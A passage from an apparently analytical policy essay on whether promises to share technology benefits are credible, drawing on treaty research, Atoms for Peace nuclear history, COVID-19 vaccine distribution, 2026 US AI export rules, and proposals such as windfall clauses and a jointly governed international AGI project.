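Some scholars found that governments mostly comply with treaties, even where enforcement is weak, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) object in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that most treaties ask governments for little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. The IAEA's voluntary fund fits this description well, because governments have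 an excellent record of paying towards its small target.

Downs and colleagues give an example of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as the cuts get deeper. A promise to share a tenth of a vaccine supply may therefore be believable when a promise to share half is not, even if the contracts are equally binding.

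This is an argument for enforcing ambitious promises more strongly, but doing so could also make governments less willing to promise anything. A binding promise limits a government's freedom to respond to surprises, so governments may insist on weaker terms or stay out. Non-binding agreements are easier to reach, and governments can revise them as they learn. WHO's members unanimously adopted the non-binding influenza framework, whereas negotiators have spent more than a year arguing over the contracts for the Pandemic Agreement.

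Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether stricter treaties attract fewer countries, using more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on ratification. Countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes. This suggests that negotiators can often add enforcement without driving countries away. However, the study covers only concluded treaties, so it would miss any negotiations that collapsed over demands for enforcement.

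How much recipients get depends on the share promised, how much of the supply the promise covers and how much of the promised share arrives. In a hypothetical case, companies with 60% of the world's vaccine capacity sign contracts to share 10% of their output and deliver 80% of that. Recipients get 4.8% of the world's supply. If companies with 90% of capacity instead make a political pledge to share 20% and deliver only 30% of that, recipients get 5.4%. A pledge could therefore provide more vaccine than a contract even if it is kept less well. Recipients might still reasonably prefer the contracts because they could plan around them.

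Negotiators can also combine the two, as the influenza framework does by using binding company contracts within a non-binding agreement between governments. But Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding arrangements often work as rivals. The American deals for pathogen samples could compete with WHO's system by giving countries and companies a way around it.

### Safeguards that work before a crisis

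Since courts are slow and governments can override contracts, the most useful protections are those already in place when a shortage starts. Paying in advance can get factories built sooner, but the buyer risks losing the money if the seller doesn't deliver. Gavi spent a year in arbitration to recover part of its advance from Novavax. Paying in stages, as the factory reaches agreed milestones, would reduce that risk. A deposit that the seller forfeits if it fails to deliver would protect the buyer better, though few sellers would offer one when every buyer is competing for the same vaccine.

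Stock held outside the supplier's territory is harder for the supplier to take back. The Tamiflu that Roche had donated reached poor countries within weeks in 2009, and the IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan similarly protects against a change in a supplier's policy. The country that stores the goods could still block their export, so the owner needs either a firm agreement with that country or more than one storage site. This safeguard works only for goods that can be made in advance and stored, which excludes a vaccine for an unknown virus.

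For such a vaccine, buyers can spread production across several countries. If each country has a one-in-three chance of banning exports, a buyer that depends on one country has the same chance of losing its whole supply. If the supply is split equally among three countries that decide independently, that chance falls to about 4%. Spreading production makes a total cutoff less likely, but the average loss is still a third of the supply. The protection would be weaker in a severe pandemic, when governments would probably impose bans at the same time. A factory on the recipient's own territory avoids foreign export bans on finished doses, provided that it can get its ingredients.

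## Which benefits were shared, and with whom

A domestic factory protects a country against other governments' export bans, but holders have seldom helped recipients build one. The earlier cases only partly support sceptics' suspicion that holders keep the best for themselves and that what they give away is surplus, late or a generation old.

| Field | What recipients got fairly readily | What holders kept or shared late | Main reason |
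|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Radioisotopes, training, research reactors | Enrichment and reprocessing | Fear of weapons |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Spare doses, mostly from late 2021 | Doses in the first half of 2021 | Demand at home |
| Genetic resources | Up-front payments, training, seeds | Most of the income from finished products | Profit |

Only the vaccines closely fit the suspicion that holders share only what is surplus or out of date. Donations grew once rich countries had doses to spare, and some of those doses were close to expiry. With genetic resources, companies mainly withheld money, and the seeds in the Plant Treaty's pool were neither surplus nor out of date. The age of a nuclear technology is a poor guide to whether suppliers shared it. Suppliers still guard enrichment, which dates from the Second World War, but in 1955 the United States published engineering details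 of power plants it had not finished building.

### Three innocent explanations

A holder might keep its best technology because its own people need it first, in which case sharing should increase when output does. It might share only older technology because that is safer to release, in which case sharing should increase when recipients accept inspections or the holder adds safeguards. Or recipients might lack the skills to use newer technology as soon, in which case training should help. A holder that still refuses after the obstacle has gone probably wants to keep the value of exclusivity.

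Demand at home explains the vaccine record well, but this explanation applies only to rival goods. It might also have applied to Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material, since uranium-235 was scarce and he was building up the American arsenal. But the historian John Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, quotes advice from Eisenhower's aides to offer an amount "which we could handle from our stockpile" but which the Soviet Union would struggle to match. The Soviets would then have to either give up material for weapons or look less peaceful than the Americans. Krige puts the eventual American contribution at 40,000 kg, which presumably includes material for bilateral deals as well as the 5,000 kg offered to the IAEA. The United States was sharing a surplus, since its arsenal kept growing throughout.

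### Whether older technology is safer to share

Radioisotopes were the first nuclear benefit that the United States shared widely after the war, and they were cheap for it to make. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that its reactors at Oak Ridge could make 200 millicuries of carbon-14 in a few weeks for about $10,000. The same amount from particle accelerators would have cost well over $1 million. European laboratories were so short of isotopes in 1947 that one correspondent said they could have worked for months on "the bottle-washings we throw away".

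The AEC still hesitated. One commissioner, Lewis Strauss, argued that isotopes would help foreign scientists with metallurgy and petroleum chemistry, which mattered in war. The other four outvoted him, and exports began that year with 28 isotopes for research and medical treatment. Recipients had to report on their work every six months and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit. Strauss later stopped a small shipment of phosphorus-32 to the University of Helsinki because he feared it might reach the Soviet Union. The isotopes were cheap and plentiful, so scarcity cannot explain this caution.

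The caution may have been excessive for isotopes, but some apparently harmless help proved dangerous. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was training for scientists or research reactors. If he is right, suppliers cannot make nuclear sharing safe just by withholding the most advanced equipment.

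In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans (2011) argues instead that such help may often seriously hamper a developing country's weapons ambitions. He draws on Albert Hirschman's theory that unhappy members of an organisation can leave or speak up. Foreign training gives scientists more power to do both. For instance, a physicist with contacts abroad can emigrate, and a weapons programme slows down when it loses its best people.

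Hymans's main evidence is a case study of Yugoslavia under Tito, which can show that this happens but not how often. Fuhrmann covers many more countries, but their interest in weapons may have come before the help, as with the IAEA's fuel-cycle projects. The evidence suggests that sharing reactors and training carried some risk, but it doesn't establish how much.

What suppliers do once a danger has passed gives some indication of whether safety was their real reason for limiting access. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the US government lifted its limits on Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 after reviewing the security concerns. This fits a safety motive, although American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

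### What competition did to secrecy

The United States became more generous with nuclear technology as it lost its monopoly. By 1951 Britain and Canada were supplying isotopes on much looser terms, and by 1953 the Soviet Union had tested both a fission bomb and a thermonuclear device. Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union all had reactors at some stage of development. Withholding reactor technology would no longer have kept it from other countries, so Eisenhower's programme extended sharing from isotopes to the reactors that produced them.

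The United States exhibited a working reactor at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. Technically qualified visitors could operate it, and Switzerland bought it afterwards for $180,000. By the following February, the Atomic Energy Commission had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports and fully declassified about a third of them. Part of the purpose was to help American companies, which had been reluctant to invest in nuclear power.

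Competition reduces *G*, the gain from withholding in the credibility condition, because a holder gains little by withholding a benefit that others can also supply. None of the three innocent explanations covers this effect. Because of it, recipients should also expect less from a holder with a long lead than from one whose competitors are close behind.

However, American officials did not let foreigners help develop the next reactors, though foreigners could learn a great deal about those that Americans had already designed. In February 1955 Eisenhower's advisers considered inviting foreign scientists to help build an experimental power reactor in the United States. Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, opposed the idea partly because it would give the scientists very advanced American designs, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1955). The military chiefs also worried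 about security.

### Countries judged unready

At the same meeting Robert Cutler, who ran the council's planning, called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technology to use it. Eisenhower answered that a reactor takes years to build, which would leave enough time to train people to run it.

Cutler's view largely prevailed in practice. A secret progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957) describes help for poorer countries as centred on scientific training, research laboratories, and isotopes for medicine and farming, while Western Europe and Japan were planning power stations. This division was sensible in the 1950s, when nuclear electricity was unproven and a country with few engineers could benefit more from a radiotherapy department than from a reactor.

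However, any holder can call a recipient unready, and the recipient will find it hard to prove otherwise. Eisenhower's reply suggests checking whether the holder is helping to remove the obstacle. The United States did some of this by bringing about 300 foreign students to courses that started in March 1955. In 2021 many countries did lack cold storage and staff for COVID-19 vaccines, but the money to fix that also came late.

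### Transfers that do not fit the pattern

Some recipients got the latest technology and the means to produce it. AstraZeneca licensed its COVID-19 vaccine to the Serum Institute of India before any regulator had approved it. The institute was soon making the same vaccine that Britain and the EU were competing for. Brazil also produced two foreign vaccines domestically. AstraZeneca had less to lose than most companies from sharing how to make its vaccine, because it had agreed to sell it at no profit during the pandemic.

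These licences mostly helped countries that already had large vaccine factories. Even a complete transfer of know-how to one recipient can do almost nothing for other countries. African countries waiting for the Serum Institute's doses, for example, gained little from its licence while India was blocking exports.

Governments have also shared the most sensitive kinds of nuclear technology. France, for example, helped Israel build a plant for extracting plutonium. Matthew Kroenig assembled a dataset of such transfers and found that a supplier's strategic position best predicted whether it would make them. He found no support for economic explanations. A supplier may therefore share its most dangerous technology if it expects the recipient's new strength to cause more trouble for its rivals than for itself.

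Commerce can spread new technology faster than donations can. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to foreign and American customers on the same day. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source AI models, hundreds of millions of times in total, and that prices for advanced models are falling. They say formal benefit-sharing might be redundant if markets spread the benefits widely anyway. That is plausible for models that companies want to sell, but markets offer little to people who cannot pay, and nothing when a company or government decides that a model is too valuable or dangerous to sell abroad.

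### What the United States wanted from Atoms for Peace

Kroenig's finding suggests that what a supplier shares may depend heavily on who is asking. American officials acknowledged this in private. The 1957 progress report lists the aims of the peaceful nuclear programme: to keep American leadership, speed up nuclear development in friendly countries, hold the non-communist world together, forestall Soviet success in the field, secure access to uranium and other raw materials, and prevent diversion to weapons.

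The report describes the first phase of the programme as "political rather than technical" and counts 43 bilateral agreements among its main political achievements. It also notes that, more than three years after Eisenhower's speech, the United States had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched material to any one country. This was partly because reactors take time to build.

Officials also thought the programme had made American nuclear testing more acceptable abroad, although they admitted they couldn't measure this. Krige goes further and calls Atoms for Peace a propaganda exercise, meant to distract attention from the expansion of the American arsenal. He presents it partly as a response to the outcry over the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. But Bravo took place in March 1954, nearly three months after the speech, so it can help explain only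 why the United States continued the programme.

Sharing brought the Americans information as well as goodwill. In 1950, a State Department panel had recommended in a classified appendix that scientists use international meetings to learn what other countries were doing. More than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries attended the Geneva conference, where the competence of Soviet scientists and engineers surprised the Americans. The conditions on isotopes had also provided information, because the right to visit foreign laboratories let the United States follow their research as well as check for misuse.

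The benefits were real whatever the donor's motives. A hospital in an allied country, for example, could treat patients with American isotopes. But the motives did affect which countries came first. Eisenhower wanted to move quickly with Turkey, calling the Turks strong allies who badly needed more power. Turkey signed the first agreement for a research reactor in June 1955, and two other NATO members, Greece and Portugal, soon followed. Belgium, Argentina and Brazil, which Krige describes as major suppliers of uranium, were also early recipients. Franco's Spain, which had a military agreement with the United States, and apartheid South Africa, which had uranium, were early recipients too.

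In *The Wretched Atom*, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin (2023) explains that the promise of atomic plenty began as a propaganda tool, but governments around the world then adopted it for other purposes. Some wanted energy independence or a modern economy, and some wanted cover for a bomb programme. The UCSB Department of History's summary of the book adds that later American presidents used the promise to gain leverage over weapons programmes, dominate uranium markets and secure oil. India was wary of American leverage from the start. By 1957 American officials had noticed that India did not want to depend on the United States and seemed to be planning its own supply of nuclear material.

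### Which countries got nuclear help

These examples might be unrepresentative, since historians tend to write about the most political deals. Fuhrmann tested the pattern statistically, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 to look for the kinds of relationship that made an agreement more likely.

Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that nuclear suppliers favoured their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. It found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers were following non-proliferation norms. Fuhrmann argues that nuclear trade strengthens the buyer as well as earning money for the seller, so suppliers would rather sell to friends than to potential opponents.

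The study covers half a century and many suppliers, so it is much stronger evidence than the American examples alone. However, it measures agreements rather than deliveries, and the 1957 report shows that the two can differ widely. Allies also trade more with each other and their officials meet often, so convenience may explain some of the association. Some benefits also reached countries outside the alliances. The United States sold heavy water to India, which belonged to neither bloc, and the IAEA was not supposed to choose projects by political alignment.

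Donors of COVID-19 vaccine could also favour their friends, by giving doses directly or by naming the recipients of doses sent through COVAX. China, Russia and India also had vaccines of their own or made them under licence, so a poor country could look beyond Western donors. If donors send vaccine mainly to friends, as Fuhrmann found with nuclear agreements, the recipients will tend to vote with the donor or think well of it even if the gift changed nothing. To test whether the gifts bought goodwill, researchers would have to compare attitudes before and after the doses arrived, in countries that got them and in similar countries that did not.

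### American AI exports in late 2026

The United States is now promoting its AI abroad for reasons similar to those of Eisenhower's advisers. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department programme to help companies sell packages of AI technology to other countries had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as expected. Officials said America had to win a race with China, but warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work.

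In August the State Department launched a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). By 17 November the Commerce Department had selected its first 33 export packages, each put together by several companies. Companies could apply from 30 November to pursue specific sales abroad (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). Selection does not guarantee government support, because federal rules make any assistance conditional (EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia*, 2026).

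These are sales, so they count as benefit-sharing only to the extent that they give foreigners something they would not otherwise have got. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would have pursued anyway. They want the government to use it as a tool of economic statecraft, which might produce more additional sales but would probably also tie them more closely to American interests. A hospital in a country of little strategic importance would have no particular reason to expect help.

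In November 2026, the U.S. government introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one. But days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American officials now use as a name for AI in general.)

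The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites as its reason a higher-than-normal risk that chips in these countries will be diverted. It also restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or stricter controls. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as compatible with spreading American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use.

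Commercial interests and worries about smuggling, as well as alignment with the United States, seem to have influenced who faced the new requirement. It applied to Thailand, a formal American ally, and to Brazil, which is not an enemy and was one of the first countries to sign a nuclear agreement in the 1950s. China was not completely cut off either. The government approved licences for more than 879,000 AI chips intended for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), although the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

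Because China is the other leading developer, some countries can choose their supplier. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid as a way for the two countries to compete for soft power. They think it could matter more than aid, because many middle-sized powers give aid but few can supply AI. They expect sharing on these terms to concentrate power further and do little to help poorer countries develop their own AI.

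### Whether influence makes a promise more credible

A holder that shares for influence has a reason to keep its promise, because failing to deliver would damage the relationships it is trying to build. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had this worry in February 1955, when he warned the National Security Council that the United States would be in serious trouble if its offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". He dreaded the Soviet Union getting ahead, and that fear led him to argue for doing more to deliver. If American speeches had promised more than the country had delivered, he thought, this might usefully push it to catch up.

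In the credibility condition, influence adds to *V*, the value of continued cooperation. In the first example, where *δ* was 0.8, the holder kept its promise as long as it would gain no more than 11 by breaking it. If the recipient's friendship were worth an extra 1 per period to the holder indefinitely, that limit would rise by 4, to 15. If each period instead brought a one-in-four chance that the rivalry that made the friendship valuable would end, the limit would rise by only 1.5, to 12.5. In either case, the holder would still break its promise in a crisis that raised the gain from withholding to 20.

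The Tarapur fuel shipments followed this logic. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped persuade Carter to send uranium to India in 1980, but the United States stopped supplying fuel soon afterwards. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026, close allies could not get an exemption. In both cases the United States had reason to share in order to gain influence, but other concerns outweighed it.

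A holder's influence also depends on being able to stop sharing. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can create dependencies that leading AI states may use to influence recipients, and that some of those states may see this as an advantage. A recipient that votes against the holder or buys from a rival might then lose its supply. Such a holder is promising a share of the benefits only while the recipient acts as the holder wants, and it may want to withhold them occasionally so that others take the threat seriously. The promise is therefore fairly credible to a steady ally but much less credible to a country that wants to stay neutral.

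Cold War rivalry helped to create the IAEA, but donors still pay reliably into its Technical Cooperation Fund after the Cold War's end, because they want other countries to cooperate with inspections and the cost is small. Giving through a shared institution probably helps too, since no single donor can choose the projects or cut off all the aid.

Recipients can improve their position while at least two suppliers are competing for them, because a supplier that had decisively won would no longer have to worry about its customers going elsewhere. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use its market to demand better terms, including what it needs to develop advanced AI locally. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so the company would have a lot to lose by refusing. Know-how and equipment already in India would also keep some of their value if American or Chinese policy changed.

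## Would a superintelligent advisor's answers be easier to share?

A superintelligent advisor, an AI that only answers questions, would mostly produce know-how, which is hard to take back once a country has it. Whoever controls the advisor might therefore find a promise to share its answers easier to keep than holders of vaccines or uranium did.

The holder of a vaccine's design can send it to every laboratory in an afternoon and still have it. Ministers would not have to choose between supplying their own voters and supplying foreigners, and the design would not expire in a warehouse as doses do. A country that received the design could pass it on to its neighbours, so no single government could easily stop it from spreading. The advisor could also adapt the design to an older factory and write the training course for its staff. If the holder loses nothing by sharing an answer, the gain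 from withholding it (*G* in the credibility condition) is close to zero, and even a mild concern for reputation is enough to keep the promise.

Companies have sometimes shared knowledge in this way. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties, and could still fit the belt to every car it made. The design spread quickly and has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

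Some people call AI itself a global public good for similar reasons. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a public good must also be impossible to withhold, and that American limits on technology exports challenge this description. A good that many people can use at once but that its owner can withhold, such as a satellite network, is a "club good". An advisor's answers would be club goods until someone published them. The hopeful argument therefore shows that sharing an answer could be nearly free, but not that the holder would want to share it.

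### Computing time for new questions

Copying an existing answer is free, but producing a new one takes computing time that can't be used for other problems. Suppose an advisor can work through 1,000 hard problems a month, and its holder has promised 100 of them to other countries. If the holder's own agencies bring 700 problems in a month, it can keep the promise without turning any of them away. If they bring 1,500, every foreign problem displaces a domestic one, much as each vaccine dose exported in early 2021 left one fewer for the producing country's own residents.

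Advanced chips were already scarce when Belfield (2024) examined their supply in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many steps in making them depended on one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group had between six and 59 manufacturers. The cost of running a given AI model has been falling, which makes its answers easier to share. But Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that models do better at mathematics and reasoning when they use more computing power on a question, so a holder can usually find a use for spare capacity.

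In a pandemic, at least, the shortage of computing time should be milder than the shortage of vaccines was, because governments want answers to many of the same questions and a vaccine design produced for one government can serve them all. Computing time would be harder to share in a war or a trade dispute, when each side wants to know how to beat the other.

### Factories and materials

A recipient may also be unable to use an answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Serum Institute of India could use AstraZeneca's recipe because it already had enormous factories, but most African countries could not have used it. Publishing a recipe can add only as many doses as suitable idle factories can make. If there are no such factories, it adds nothing until someone builds them.

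Knowledge of how to train advanced AI is likewise of little use without chips and data. Dennis and colleagues add that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

A superintelligent advisor could narrow this gap more than an ordinary patent does, for instance by designing a cheaper factory or finding a substitute for a scarce ingredient. It could not supply steel, electricity or trained staff, so poor countries would still need money and equipment. Holders lose the use of these when they give them away, and have often been slow to provide them.

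### Why a holder might keep what it could copy for free

The inventors of the obstetric forceps kept a life-saving technology secret even though sharing the idea would have taken almost no effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount that the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the instrument in the early 1600s and hid it in bags and under surgical drapes for more than three generations. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device that he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. The Chamberlens could have described their forceps and still used them, but they would have lost their advantage over other practitioners, which was the instrument's exclusivity value.

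Suppose one of two states holds a piece of advice that is worth 10 to each state that uses it. If the holder doesn't share the advice, it gains another 8 at the other state's expense, perhaps by winning contracts or territory.

| | Holder | Other state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the holder has it | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Both have it | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Sharing doubles the total from 10 to 20 and copying is free, but sharing still costs the holder 8, so *G* is 8. In the first section, the penalty was 3 and future cooperation was worth another 8. With those figures the limit is 11, which is more than *G*, so the holder keeps its promise. If the holder no longer needs the other state, the limit falls to 3, which is less than *G*, and the holder breaks its promise.

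The two states could still make a deal. The other state gains 18 by getting the advice, so any payment between 8 and 18 leaves both better off than if the holder kept the advice to itself. However, a poor state may not be able to pay even 8. Part of the payment would also be for escaping harm, which is closer to protection money than to benefit-sharing.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analyses this difference between private and shared gains in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He imagines an economy in which everyone will have 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad, and can trade claims to that corn in advance. If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, he can sell his claim to bad-year corn, which only he knows is worthless, and buy 133 more units of good-year corn. His whole gain comes from the people he trades with. If everyone learns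 the news at once, prices adjust and they all end up with the 200 units they would have had anyway.

A public forecast becomes useful once people can change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's second version, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come only if the year is good or only if it is bad. A public forecast lets everyone choose correctly. A secret forecast is still worth far more to its holder than a public one, so the holder can have a strong reason to withhold information that would help everyone.

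### A cure, a forecast and a weapon design

A promise to share "the advisor's answers" would cover things with very different exclusivity values.

A cure is worth having mainly because it works, and curing a patient abroad takes nothing from a patient at home. If the disease is infectious, curing foreigners also makes the holder's own people safer, so *G* could even be negative. The remaining reason to withhold a cure is commercial, which can be a strong one. Google DeepMind made its AlphaFold systems, which predict the shapes of proteins, accessible to other researchers. In February 2026 its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, but kept it proprietary, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) offered only "a glimpse at a subset" of its abilities.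 The company has drug-development deals potentially worth billions of pounds, so it has much to lose by publishing its methods, however easy they are to copy. Its advantage may not last, since the maker of an open-source rival described IsoDDE as a baseline to match and then pass.

An inventor can sometimes profit from a discovery without keeping it exclusive. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who spent years trying, mostly without success, to protect his patent on the cotton gin. He could instead have bet on the price of cotton or cotton land, since he knew about the machine before anyone else. The holder of a superintelligent advisor could buy lithium mines and then give away the design of a better battery. This would make the holder more willing to share inventions, though some of its profit would come at the expense of whoever sold it the mines.

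A trading forecast has little value except to whoever has it first. The holder might not keep it secret for long, because a speculator who has placed a bet benefits when the news comes out and prices move. A holder could therefore publish every forecast its advisor made and still keep nearly all the gains by trading first. Recipients would need to get each forecast at the same time as the holder. But Hirshleifer shows that cautious people might pay to stop an announcement made before they have had a chance to trade, because it leaves the unlucky ones unable to insure against their losses. Forecasts that help people prepare, such as drought warnings, are much better candidates for sharing.

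A sensible promise to share a superintelligent advisor's answers would exclude weapon designs. A weapon design is valuable mostly because a rival state lacks it or a defence against it. Sharing it with that rival could leave both states worse off than if neither had it, and spreading it more widely would endanger everyone else.

Many answers could be used to help or to harm. A list of flaws in widely used software would help the people who maintain it fix them, but it would also help anyone who attacked before the repairs were finished. Outsiders also would not know which questions the holder had asked, so the holder could publish a hundred cures, keep the answers that gave it power over other countries, and still appear to have kept its promise.

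### A decisive lead or great abundance

A state whose advisor gave it a decisive lead, one that no rival could overcome, would have more to gain by withholding the advisor's answers. In the example, the value of exclusivity might rise from 8 to 80 if sole access let the state outmanoeuvre all the others. The state would also have less to fear or want from other countries, for the reasons given in the first section.

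Rivals have more leverage before the lead becomes decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could sabotage a threatening AI project fairly easily, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. That threat gives a leading state a reason to offer a deal and to honour it while its project remains vulnerable. But the threat ends once the lead is decisive, which is when recipients need it most, and carrying it out could start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a "credible guarantee to benefit sharing" among possible non-violent ways to gain and use a decisive advantage, but leaves open how to make such a guarantee credible.

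The technology might help make promises to share binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that someone makes a commitment by making it impossible to break or by ensuring that they would lose something if they broke it, and suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices. For example, engineers might build an advisor that sends every medical answer to all member countries at the same moment. The paper also warns that such devices could make extortion easier and leave no way to intervene when something goes wrong. Recipients would also worry that a holder with physical control of the machine could probably modify it.

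Great abundance would make some promises much easier to keep. Suppose a country with an income of 100 has promised to give away 1 each year. If its income rises to 10,000, the same gift falls from 1% of its income to 0.01%. The country could give away 100 times as much and still be almost 100 times as rich as before. People usually value extra income less when they already have plenty, so even a selfish country might not think the savings worth breaking its promise.

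Most rich countries still give less foreign aid than the UN target, so greater wealth may not make countries more generous. Abundance also does little to reduce the value of keeping military or political power to oneself, because that power depends on being ahead of others. A country that becomes 100 times richer may fear its rival just as much if the rival does too. A dominant holder of superintelligence would therefore probably share medicines and consumer goods more readily than anything that might help another country catch up.

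### What the main proposals would do under pressure

The simplest proposals would share access to AI, the resources for developing it, or the money it earns. Others would put several countries in charge of a single project, or stop anyone from building superintelligence. These proposals differ greatly in what recipients would still have if the holder changed its mind.

Sharing access is the cheapest to start, because recipients can use the holder's system over the internet without building their own. It is also the easiest to end, as the American order of June 2026 showed. If access ended, recipients would keep the answers they already had but could not ask about a new disease. A holder that wanted to hide a broken promise could keep the service running but slow it down, or send difficult questions to a weaker model.

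Sharing resources would leave recipients with more than sharing answers would. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, with funding through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would promote access to AI and monitor safety. Only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. In a crisis, chips already in a recipient's data centre would go on working, but the holder could stop selling replacements or cut off computing power rented over the internet. The holder might also accuse a recipient of breaking the safeguards, so it would matter a great deal who decided whether the accusation was true.

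The best-known proposal for sharing proceeds is the windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. For instance, a company might promise 20% of its annual profits above $1 trillion. It would owe nothing on profits of $900 billion, and $100 billion on profits of $1.5 trillion. The promise is easy to make early because most companies expect never to have to pay.

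Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled companies competing to develop powerful AI. They found that companies benefit from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of scenarios and rarely wish to withdraw, even after learning about each other's capabilities. This is encouraging for companies that are still competing, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would behave once it had won and owed $100 billion.

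OpenAI's experience suggests that investors can put a company under pressure to abandon such a promise long before any windfall. The company originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues write that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon this structure to attract more investment. They think companies would be more likely to pay if the commitment were legally binding from the start. Even a binding clause would not cover some of the most valuable uses of an advisor, because a government that used the advisor to plan a war or a trade negotiation would not report a profit.

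Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed plan for joint control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The plan, offered as a tentative best guess, is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52% of the project, eight other founding countries together 15%, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, which mainly means that they had not trained frontier models without permission. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI.

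Half of that 10% would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.076% of the project. It would receive roughly $760 million a year if annual profits were $1 trillion. That is less than $10 per person in a country of 80 million, so the restricted access might be worth more to them than the dividend.

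The plan's voting rules would protect existing shares better than they would guarantee new benefits. The United States could not declare on its own that a country was no longer in good standing, because that would take two-thirds of the votes. But it could decide most everyday matters alone, probably including the price and limits of access, and it could block the release of any new model.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Each founding member's leaders could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and split them between the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards would reduce *G*, because a government that seized the data centres might gain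 nothing useful. They would be less effective at guaranteeing supply, because a shutdown would also cut off the hospitals and farmers who relied on the system.

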